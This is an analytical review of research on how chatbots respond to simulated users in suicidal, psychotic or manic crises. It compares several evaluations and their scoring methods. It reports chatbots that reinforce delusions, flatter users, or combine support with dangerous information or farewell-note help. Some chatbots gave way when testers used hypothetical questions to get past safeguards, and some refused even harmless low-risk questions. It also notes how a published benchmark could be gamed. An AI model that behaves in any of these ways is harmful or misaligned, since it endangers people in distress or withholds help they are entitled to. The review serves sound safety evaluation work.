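| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never | 0 |

DeepSeek's poor performance is consistent with the Wroclaw result. DeepSeek-V3 never treated the user as unwell in 30 days and mentioned professional help once, on the third day. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also never treated him as unwell. All four models responded to his decline by becoming more supportive, but they still accepted his account. Karolina Drożdż, a co-author, said that some models used lofty, mystical metaphors that strengthened the user's belief that he was chosen.

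The GPT-5.1 models are a closer test of what ChatGPT's zero might miss. Both eventually recognised the problem, but they kept presenting themselves as the user's helper and never suggested a break from the chatbot, which had become part of the delusion. Such replies could have passed in the Wroclaw study, depending on its scoring rule, because a chatbot can stay in the conversation and offer comfort without giving harmful advice.

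Sterna and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, advising a user to step away too soon. Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing this on the third day, when the user had reported little more than a bad night and thoughts of being watched through his devices. The researchers call this premature because the model had not yet explained much or helped him test his fears against the evidence. Others might reasonably prefer an early referral to a late one. Claude Opus 4.5 also advised stepping away frequently but gave much more emotional support than Haiku, which suggests that a chatbot can do both. This comparison is tentative because the raters agreed poorly on emotional support.

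They agreed well enough on clinical framing to make the broad differences credible. But each model went through the script only once, and in a second run GPT-5.1 Instant's first recognition might not have come on day 7. The script was also fixed, so the user's messages never depended on the chatbot's replies. A real person might have calmed down after a good reply or escalated faster after a bad one.

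Results for ChatGPT also depend on which version the researchers test. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, reporting on the study published as *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, describes Grok and Gemini as encouraging a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model slowed the conversation down. GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version in Shen and colleagues' test, and GPT-5.1 began framing the conversation in clinical terms earlier than GPT-4o in the IDEAS test. A clean record in Wroclaw is therefore plausible for a recent model, but we can infer little from it about older or free ones.

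### Why ChatGPT's two results differ

The three Wroclaw studies counted different failures, and ChatGPT's results vary with them.

| Study | What counted against a chatbot | ChatGPT's result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 chatbots (2025) | A missing, wrong or weak response to suicide risk | Marginal or inadequate |
| Suicide study (2026) | Facilitating information on the sixth day | 6 of 9 conversations |
| Psychosis study (2026) | Potentially harmful advice | None recorded |

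DeepSeek and Replika did badly in both 2026 studies. Only ChatGPT did well on psychosis but poorly on the sixth-day suicide check, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest number of psychosis conversations per product that fits the other products' percentages is 19. If ChatGPT had that many, and the same underlying failure rate in both tests, all six of its failures would fall among the nine suicide conversations only about once in 4,500 times. The odds would be less extreme if the conversations weren't independent.

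A failure to detect the user's distress does not explain the results either, since ChatGPT gave crisis contacts in all nine suicide conversations. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or at risk, cannot explain them by itself, because a chatbot that agreed with everyone should also have agreed that the neighbours were plotting.

A likelier explanation is that the researchers tested ChatGPT differently in the two studies. In the sixth-day suicide check they tried to get past its safeguards, for instance with hypothetical questions, but Nauka w Polsce mentions no such attempt in the psychosis study. If there was none, the zero measures what ChatGPT advises when a frightened person describes a plot, while the six out of nine measures how it responds when someone tries to get around its safeguards. The team could check this by also asking the psychosis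 questions as hypotheticals and the sixth-day suicide questions plainly.

The requests also differed. A person with delusions wants the chatbot to accept a false belief, and developers can train a model to resist that. A hypothetical question about suicide is a request for facts, much like the harmless questions the model answers every day. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports a similar split in tests by Transluce. Leading models had become far less likely to reinforce delusions or explicitly encourage suicide, but most still helped too readily with suicide-related writing and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. ChatGPT's results in Wroclaw fit that pattern, although asking for writing is not quite the same as asking for information.

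Differences in counting explain less. The suicide figures come from the most dangerous day, whereas the psychosis percentages may cover the whole week, including milder days. If ChatGPT's only failures in a 63-conversation week were the six on the sixth day, its weekly rate would be about 10%, compared with 67% for that day alone. The gap between Replika's 89% in the suicide check and its 37% on psychosis may therefore be smaller than it looks. But averaging over a week does not explain ChatGPT's clean record on psychosis, because even one failure would have put its weekly rate above zero.

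The team may also have used different versions of ChatGPT in the two studies, which could have affected the results. Running both sets of scenarios on the same version, with equal pressure in each, would show whether ChatGPT really handles psychosis more safely than suicidal ideation.

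## Tests that send a chatbot one message

Nine conversations per chatbot can show that a safeguard fails, but they are too few to measure how often. Researchers who want a rate usually run a single-message test. They send each message from a fixed set to the model in a new chat, often several times, and score every reply by the same rule. A program can send the messages, so collecting thousands of replies takes little effort, and another team can later send the same messages to a newer model.

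A large sample matters most when failures are rare. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, a researcher who runs nine independent trials has a 91% chance of seeing no harmful replies. A researcher who collects 1,000 replies can expect about ten harmful ones.

### Thirty questions graded for risk

Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues published one of the best-known tests of this kind in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, ranging from statistics and requests for support to the details of an attempt. Thirteen mental health clinicians rated each question from 1 to 5. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, they judged the risk that someone would use a reply to enable suicide. Each question's average rating put it in one of five grades, from very low to very high risk.

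In October 2024 the researchers sent every question 100 times to each of three models, producing 9,000 replies. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* identifies the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Petrova, two researchers coded a reply as direct if it answered the question with specific information, and as nondirect if it deflected, generalised or refused.

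All three models refused every very-high-risk question, and GPT-4o mini and Claude answered every very-low-risk one. Between those extremes, the clinicians' risk grade poorly predicted whether a model would answer. GPT-4o mini answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time. Some of its low-risk refusals were failures, because it often declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A lower rate of direct answers is therefore not always safer.

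HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and those graded low, medium or high. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice those of GPT-4o mini, and Gemini's were about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's. Claude directly answered 69% of high-risk questions, a smaller share than GPT-4o mini did, so it must have been more direct than GPT-4o mini on low- and medium-risk questions.

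These percentages are less precise than the total of 9,000 replies might lead readers to expect. Only five of the 30 questions were graded high-risk, so GPT-4o mini's 78% comes from 500 replies to five questions. The model may have nearly always answered four of them and nearly always refused the fifth. Another five high-risk questions might give quite a different figure. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between grades does not prove that the models treated them alike.

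### Why the middle grades were inconsistent

For the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions, the wording is nearly enough to determine how a chatbot should reply. Asking which state has the highest suicide rate is harmless from almost anyone, while few people would ask for instructions on how to die for an innocent reason. A question in the middle might come from a novelist, a nurse, a worried parent or someone making a plan. The clinicians were rating this uncertainty about purpose, so the middle grades contain the questions whose purpose is hardest to tell from the wording.

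A developer has to decide whether to risk answering such questions too often or too rarely, and the three companies' models differed. Gemini directly answered only 20% of high-risk questions, but also only 25% of very-low-risk ones. GPT-4o mini and Claude answered most questions at both risk levels.

McBain and colleagues also point out that a model may refuse because of a particular word rather than because it has recognised the risk. A model that relied on alarming words would refuse some harmless questions and answer some dangerous ones that were phrased neutrally. GPT-4o mini and Claude often directly answered questions about which methods were most lethal, which can read like requests for statistics.

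Some of the inconsistency may come from the grades. A medium average can mean that all 13 clinicians saw a moderate risk, or that some saw a high risk and others almost none. The panel was also a small convenience sample, so different clinicians might have graded some questions higher or lower.

*Beyond Simulations* reports that the problem persisted when the test was repeated on newer OpenAI models. The table gives the share of direct answers for the three grades that have published figures for all six models.

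| Clinicians' grade | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 answered far fewer high-risk questions than the older GPT-4o mini, but the newer GPT-5.1 returned to GPT-4o mini's rate. GPT-5.1 answered very-high-risk questions directly 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question that it answered directly 81% of the time. A test without that question would have found almost no direct answers at this risk level.

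Four of the six researchers who repeated the study work for Slingshot AI, which makes the competing chatbot Ash. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, largely because it declined to answer most questions about suicide, including harmless ones. It gave direct answers to only about 5% of very-low-risk questions.

### Two thousand messages and an automated judge

McBain and colleagues wrote their own questions. *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, instead draws on about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forum posts and some synthetic conversations. The team defined six categories of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm without intent to die, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour.

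The test set was a random sample of 2,046 messages. The researchers dropped two because GPT-4o mini, which sorted the messages, put each one in a different category on each of three tries. Of the remaining 2,044 messages, 1,231 showed no crisis and 380 expressed suicidal ideation. Five models then replied to each message three times, with no instructions and no earlier conversation.

GPT-4o mini also served as an automated judge, a language model that scores replies against a written rubric in place of a human rater. It scored each reply three times from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and the researchers counted a reply as harmful only if it got a 1 every time.

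Across the whole test set, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% to 2.79%. Messages without a crisis make up 60% of the set and lower those figures, so the table covers only suicidal ideation. Each model gave 1,140 replies in this category, and the counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% interval | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | 0.35% | 0.14 to 0.90% | 4.93 |
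| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11 | 0.96% | 0.54 to 1.72% | 4.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1.14% | 0.67 to 1.94% | 3.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25 | 2.19% | 1.49 to 3.22% | 4.33 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 73 | 6.40% | 5.12 to 7.98% | 4.48 |

Grok is clearly worse than the rest, which nine trials per model could not have shown. The order of the top three is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The intervals should also be somewhat wider, because the 1,140 replies answer only 380 different messages. DeepSeek's 11 harmful replies could have come from as few as four messages.

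Ranking the chatbots by mean score would have been misleading. Grok's mean is well above GPT-4o mini's, yet Grok gave more than five times as many harmful replies. GPT-4o mini often gave a stock reply that expressed sympathy, said it could not help and suggested a professional. The judge usually gave this reply a middling score, so many cold but harmless replies lowered GPT-4o mini's mean more than 73 harmful replies lowered Grok's.

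All five models did worse on self-harm without intent to die, where the share of harmful replies ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 nano to 17.5% for Grok. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had trouble when users showed distress indirectly or simply asked for information. When Grok and Llama gave harmful replies, they typically gave a brief caution and then detailed instructions. The mixture of concern and dangerous content that the Wroclaw team reported can therefore appear in reply to a single message, without a week of conversation beforehand.

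The reliability of these rates depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini. Two experts scored a separate set of replies with the same rubric. GPT-4o mini came within one point of an expert's score 84% of the time, compared with 95% for the two experts with each other. It was about as likely to score too low as too high, and there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own replies, which received the lowest average score of the five models.

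But agreement within one point is a loose test when the result depends on the difference between a 1 and a 2. If the judge wrongly gave the lowest score to one safe reply in 200, that alone would produce a harmful rate of 0.5%, more than GPT-5 nano's total. Missed harmful replies would lower the measured rate. The large gap between Grok and the other models would probably remain despite such errors, but the exact figures for the best models might be wrong.

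One expert scored replies higher than the other in 33% of cases and lower in 7%. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes such disagreement more to differences in professional philosophy than to measurement error, and argues that averaging the scores hides it. If so, an automated judge that matched the average perfectly would still apply a standard that neither expert holds.

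### Judging urgency in 112 cases

In a third test, chatbots had to recognise danger and say how soon the person needed care, a task known as triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, or short written cases, covering 28 kinds of problem at four levels of urgency each. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the person concerned or someone close to them, and included every fact needed for a decision.

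| Correct advice | Chatbots agreed | Chatbots chose something more urgent | Chatbots chose something less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or a routine appointment | 46% | 54% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate emergency care | 94% | Not possible | 6% |

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 advised more urgent care than the case called for (over-triage) and 23 advised less urgent care (under-triage). In all 23 under-triage answers, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours for an emergency. Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 together gave 14 of these answers, and seven of the 15 chatbots gave none.

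Suicide was not the main risk in any of the missed emergencies. The chatbots more often underestimated the danger to people who could no longer eat, drink or keep themselves safe, and frequently justified this by saying that the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. This is further evidence that the dangerous replies in Wroclaw did not come from a failure to recognise the danger, at least when the user describes it fully.

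A chatbot can catch more emergencies by treating more cases as emergencies. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified all 28 emergencies, but it also overrated the urgency of 24 of the 28 cases that called for assessment within a week. Across the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases more. Needless alarms take up emergency services' time and may teach users to ignore the advice.

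The middle levels were difficult for clinicians too. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. But when the researchers used only cases on which clinicians largely agreed, the chatbots still did worst on the within-a-week cases.

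Much of the problem seems to be where each chatbot sets the cutoffs between levels of urgency. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order, and the researchers raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% by relabelling each chatbot's ratings according to a fixed rule, without causing any emergencies to be missed. They derived the rule from one set of messages and checked it on differently worded messages about the same cases, so it may work less well on new cases.

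In McBain's test the chatbots often answered risky questions too readily, whereas here they recommended urgent care too readily. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can advise someone to get help and still give them dangerous information.

### Why DeepSeek did well here and badly in Wroclaw

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave a harmful reply to 0.96% of messages expressing suicidal ideation, but in Wroclaw, DeepSeek's safeguards failed in seven of nine conversations on the sixth day. Neither small samples nor persistence alone can explain a gap that large. At 0.96% per message, a tester would have to send about 157 independent messages to have a seven-in-nine (78%) chance of getting at least one harmful reply. The Wroclaw researchers must have been testing something different, and there are at least four possible differences.

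The two studies may have used different models. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version in its non-thinking mode, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. The version used for the Wroclaw result is not public. Results can vary widely between versions, as they did for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same 30 questions.

The single-message tests also used a programming interface, while the Wroclaw team may have used the consumer app, which can add its own hidden instructions, filters and memory. Extra filters should make the app safer, so this difference would help explain the gap only if DeepSeek's app adds little protection or if its instructions or memory make the model more compliant.

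Deliberate pressure is a more likely explanation. Most people whose messages are in the public datasets were looking for support, and probably few were trying to get past a safeguard, whereas the Wroclaw researchers were. Even without pressure, a low average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of request. If one in 20 of the 380 suicidal messages asked for dangerous information, and all 11 of DeepSeek's harmful replies were to those messages, its failure rate on such requests would be about 19%.

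The results for GPT-4o mini, which was included in both of the first two tests, provide some evidence for this. It gave direct answers to 78% of McBain's high-risk questions but harmful replies to only 1.14% of messages expressing suicidal ideation. The tests were scored differently, and a direct answer is not necessarily harmful, but the choice of messages probably accounts for much of the gap. *Beyond Simulations* also reports a test in which GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to between 12% and 44% of prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. None of these tests included days of earlier conversation.

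Conversation history could still have contributed, by changing either what DeepSeek wrote or how raters classified it. A judge that sees only one message may pass a factual reply that the Wroclaw researchers would count as facilitating information because they took the earlier days into account.

Asking one fixed version of DeepSeek the sixth-day questions in a new chat would help separate these explanations. If its safeguards failed only after the five days of conversation, single-message tests would miss the main danger.

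### What a single message leaves out

The messages in the triage test had a median length of 564 words and included everything a clinician would want to know. Few people in distress write like that. They may begin with a vague remark and reveal more only if someone asks, so a good chatbot would ask. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the chatbots not to ask follow-up questions because they needed an answer they could score. McBain's coding rule had a similar drawback, since both a flat refusal and a reply that gently asked why the person wanted to know would count as nondirect.

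A single message also can't show whether a chatbot that refuses at first will give in later, or whether it will connect a question to something the user disclosed on an earlier day. Automated conversation tests can address some of this by having a program play the user over many messages.

A rate per message is also a poor measure of the risk to one person. If each reply had an independent 0.96% chance of being harmful, someone who sent 50 messages during a crisis would have a 38% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. But the chances are not independent, and if harmful replies cluster around requests for information, most users will never receive one, while the few who keep making such requests will face a much higher risk than average.

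## Large automated tests with simulated conversations

To test large numbers of long conversations, researchers have a language model play the user. This model holds thousands of conversations with the chatbot, and another program scores them.

### How a program plays a person in crisis

VERA-MH, the open-source test by Belli and colleagues, deals only with suicide risk. It starts from 100 written user profiles, called personas. Each profile includes details such as the person's age, money worries, isolation, access to care, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to talk about them. Thirty personas are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Language models wrote the biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list.

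A language model then takes on one profile and chats with the product under test. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, with at most 30 turns each. Each conversation starts fresh, so nothing carries over from an earlier day.

Early simulated users didn't sound like distressed people. They wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers changed the instructions to make the messages more realistic. They also told the simulated users to leave if they expected no more useful information, and many now leave frustrated.

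Another model, the automated judge, then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five criteria: detecting a possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and keeping to the limits of an AI. Within each criterion, the judge starts with the most serious failures. A "yes" means the chatbot failed in that way, and sets the rating to either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". The chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault on any question. In an earlier version, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and the researchers could not tell why it had chosen a rating. Now a developer can see which question the chatbot failed.

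Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 percentages for each model, one for every combination of criterion and rating, and chose not to give overall scores. They put the cost of testing one company's model at about $220 in May 2026.

The grid shows where a model is weak, but it can hide the combination that the Wroclaw team reported. Suppose a model is rated best practice for guiding users to human care in 90% of conversations, and high potential for harm for fuelling dangerous behaviour in 20%. If both figures cover the same conversations, between 10% and 20% of them received both ratings, but the grid doesn't show the exact share. The researchers already have a rating on each criterion for every conversation, so they could easily publish the overlap.

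VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a company that sells mental-health services. The company's president, Adam Chekroud, co-authored the test and argues in Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* that AI should meet standards as rigorous as those for clinicians. Spring Health could gain if general-purpose chatbots look unsafe or if its test becomes the industry standard. However, anyone can inspect the code, profiles and rubric, and the company did not launch the test alongside a particular product.

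Publishing everything also makes the test easier to game. A developer could train a model on the 100 profiles, or run the test several times and announce the best result. Companies already have a reason to try. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, epachesky reports that a wellness app called Flourish has cited its VERA-MH score, supposedly the highest, as a sign of its safety.

### Fifty thousand conversations with 157 simulated users

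The nonprofit Transluce ran a much larger test and published it on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users and 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The users had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. The conversations contained over a million messages in total, an average of about ten from each side per conversation.

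Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The effect on people in crisis is well understood for half of these behaviours and less clear-cut for the rest, such as helping a user write fiction about suicide.

The 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model variant. If a researcher sees no failures in nine independent conversations, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the true failure rate is still 34%. With no failures in 650, it is only 0.6%. The actual gain in precision is smaller, because each variant had about four conversations with each of the same 157 simulated users. If repeat conversations with the same user always had the same result, the upper limit would be about 2.3%. It would be higher for suicidal ideation alone, since many of the users had other conditions.

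Simulated users also allow fair comparisons between models. Transluce could test a 2024 model and a 2026 model with the same simulated users, which no study of real users could do.

The anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied should make the simulated users more like real ChatGPT and Claude users, but they also mean that two of the companies being tested provided some of the test material. Transluce has published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and disclosed the conditions under which it worked. It has also released the transcripts and the judges' results, so sceptical researchers can rescore the conversations.

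### Support and harm in the same reply

When tested through the programming interface, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did much more than older ones to connect users with human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations across models, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) adds that the Chinese models did worse overall and were less likely to direct users to other people, which is consistent with DeepSeek's poor results in Wroclaw.

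Most of the remaining problems, including help with suicide-related writing, occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. In the few cases where recent models gave practical help with preparing for death, they typically helped write farewell notes to loved ones.

Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. Older systems were more likely to behave harmfully without expressing concern, so the mixture is a limited improvement.

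Transluce's result is also the closest parallel to the Wroclaw finding. In both studies a chatbot offered support, which suggests it had picked up some sign of danger, and then did what the user asked. The requests differed, though, because a farewell note contains no information about how to die. The result makes it more believable that a chatbot would combine help and harm in this way, but it does not confirm that ChatGPT gives dangerous information two times in three.

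"Almost never" is hard to reconcile with six failures in nine. Deliberate pressure is again the most likely reason for the difference. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, but they were not necessarily trying to defeat a filter.

Testing through the programming interface instead of the app probably explains little of the gap for ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer. DeepSeek and Replika gave no such access, so the question is still open for them.

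Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar divide in tests by the company Mpathic. Models did fairly well when suicide risk was explicit, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies, but almost all models struggled with subtler signs. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of Mpathic, said that the quality of advice tends to fall in long conversations. Developers may have concentrated on obvious crises partly because testers have. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which announces a benchmark for more everyday problems, most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies.

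OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's report showed "encouraging progress" and that it was doing more work with clinicians. Anthropic said that such reports help show where its safeguards hold and where they can improve, and pointed to its training and its classifiers for signs of crisis. Megan Jones Bell of Google said that Gemini continues to improve. None of the statements Axios quoted addressed the mixed replies. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, expects some failures whatever the companies do, and thinks the remedy is to anticipate them rather than build a perfect model.

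### An audit of how conversations go wrong

Veith Weilnhammer, who also led the triage test, and Matthew Nour wanted to know which users a chatbot is most likely to harm, and at what point in the conversation. Their audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a February preprint (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes the method in detail.

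The researchers were looking for harm that builds up over a conversation through apparently supportive replies, none of which breaks a rule by itself. A depressed user might say that everything is hopeless and that they have stopped seeing friends. The chatbot says this is understandable, the user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot sympathises with that too, worsening the depression.

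Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 users, each with a psychological vulnerability and an aim for the conversation. Each user had three conversations with each of nine models, 810 conversations in total, and each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges. An automated judge then scored each exchange and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

The audit's "more than 90,000 ratings" therefore all come from those 810 conversations. Each of the 6,367 exchanges and each whole conversation received 13 scores, which makes about 93,300. Scoring the same transcript on more dimensions describes it better but adds no new users. Each model had 90 conversations, only 18 of them with a depressed user. That is just twice the number that the Wroclaw team held with each chatbot on the sixth day.

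Newer models were significantly safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the users' messages, which may have given it an advantage, for example if it expresses distress in ways that it can easily recognise. Repeating the audit with another company's model writing those messages would show whether it did.

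Risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania and intermediate for those with depression. It also depended on what users wanted, and chatbots' replies did more to enable self-harm when depressed users romanticised their suffering. An average over all users would have hidden this difference, as would a test with only a few depressed users who all wanted the same thing.

Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, though more gradually with depressed users than with manic or psychotic ones. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some went wrong soon after the first exchange, and some got worse and then recovered. The simulated user was meant to stress-test the chatbot, so the later messages may have been harder to answer well, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots become less safe just because a conversation is long.

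In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the exchanges that followed were safer, according to the University of Oxford. Because the researchers changed the reply themselves, this is stronger evidence that early replies affect later exchanges than a rising average is. The university gives no figures for the size of the effect.

A better reply early on gives the chatbot a better example to continue from. The user may also respond with a less dangerous message. Either effect would give developers a reason to aim a safeguard at the first bad reply instead of waiting for an emergency.

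The experiment also suggests a way to extend the Wroclaw study. Researchers could replace some of ChatGPT's replies from the first five days with ones written by a clinician, then ask the same questions on the sixth day to see whether the earlier replies had made any difference. The Oxford result can't show this, because the audit's conversations lasted ten exchanges at most and Weilnhammer and Nour's team told the simulated users not to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm. The team wanted any harm to come from the chatbot's own behaviour and not from a forbidden request. With that restriction, the audit could hardly have detected the kind of failure that the Wroclaw researchers were looking for.

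The university also warns against treating the results as rates for ordinary use, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult.

### Recognising a crisis and leaving out the help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its central finding was that chatbots are better at spotting a crisis than at acting on it. This is probably the research that Nix reported in TIME on 9 October 2026, because it came out that month with the same central finding.

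The authors work or worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages in advance, instead of a model playing the user, so every model tested received the same words. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own checklist, with items weighted by a clinician for importance, and the checklists contain 6,901 items in all. A model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 more.

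*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that a fixed set of messages becomes less useful for testing once developers train on it. Rein and colleagues have kept half of their conversations private for this reason.

The median model met 71.4% of the weighted items and the best met 88.4%. The clinicians' ideal answers met 98.7%, but that score is slightly inflated because they revised those answers with the checklist at hand. The results for each type of item are more informative than the totals.

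| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Provide resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State the limits of an AI | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best when they only had to avoid saying something bad, and worst when they had to take an active step. At least one existing model takes each of the neglected steps far more often than the median model, so the technology is unlikely to be the obstacle. Some developers may have decided that a disclaimer in every reply would annoy or deter users.

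When a model had recognised the crisis completely, it still missed at least one resource item 35.3% of the time. In most of these cases it offered some route to human help but left out something more specific, such as the right crisis service or a safety step. The final reply offered no route to human help in 18% of these cases, or about 6% of all fully recognised crises. The whole conversation offered none in 5.5% of these cases, or about 2% of all fully recognised crises.

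ChatGPT gave a crisis contact in all nine Wroclaw conversations, which is therefore less surprising than TIME's headline might suggest. Chatbots usually give a phone number, but they are less reliable on the other parts of a good response. If the Wroclaw team had used a checklist like this one, ChatGPT might still have lost points for giving a general helpline to someone who needed a more specific service.

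Rein and colleagues scored only the final reply because it is the one the user is left with. They reasoned that good advice in an earlier reply does not make up for its absence at the end. A test for facilitating information, however, has to cover every reply. If a chatbot gives dangerous information in its second reply and a caring answer in its third and last, the user has already read the dangerous information, but it does not affect the score.

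The models scored 68.5% on the longer conversations and 74.2% on those with one message. Because these were different conversations, the gap doesn't prove that length made the replies worse. The researchers also collected 20 much longer transcripts, with about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to provoke failures in a small Google model. Eighteen of the 20 contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. The sample is small and, much like the Wroclaw result, comes from a single model under heavy pressure.

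### What each test counts as failure

| Test | Conversations | What counts against a chatbot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wroclaw, sixth day | 9 per chatbot | Facilitating information | Failures in 6, 7 and 8 of 9 |
| Transluce | More than 50,000 across 77 variants | Harmful behaviour, or too little helpful behaviour, among 14 types | Suicide almost never facilitated by recent models, but continued help with indirect requests |
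| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 90 per model | A high risk score, even if no reply breaks a rule | Newer models safer, except Grok |
| Belli and colleagues | 200 per model | Falling short of best practice on any of five criteria | A separate profile for each model, with no overall score |
| Rein and colleagues | 718 per model, run three times | Leaving out something a clinician had asked for | At least one resource item missing in 35.3% of fully recognised crises |

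A chatbot could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that answers every message with a refusal and a hotline number would give no facilitating information but would lose many of the points in *DistressBench* for compassion and calming the situation. A warm, attentive model could earn those points and still slowly reinforce a user's hopelessness, which Weilnhammer and Nour's judge would mark down.

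The simulated users in the large tests also press chatbots for dangerous information less persistently than the Wroclaw researchers did. Belli and colleagues' users can leave when the conversation stops being useful, Weilnhammer and Nour's aren't allowed to ask for instructions, and Rein and colleagues' can't rephrase a question after a refusal. Each choice has sound reasons, but together they make thousands of safe conversations weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to a user who keeps asking. The most useful follow-up to the Wroclaw study would give simulated users several days of history and let them try again after a refusal, with enough repetitions to measure how often the safeguards hold.

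### How reliable are automated judges?

All of these large tests depend on a language model to judge the transcripts. Researchers check its judgments by having clinicians score some of the same conversations and measuring agreement, usually with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that the majority of their experts agreed with the model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The kappa was 0.667, which implies that guessing would have produced agreement about half the time and that the model got two-thirds of the way from there to 100%.

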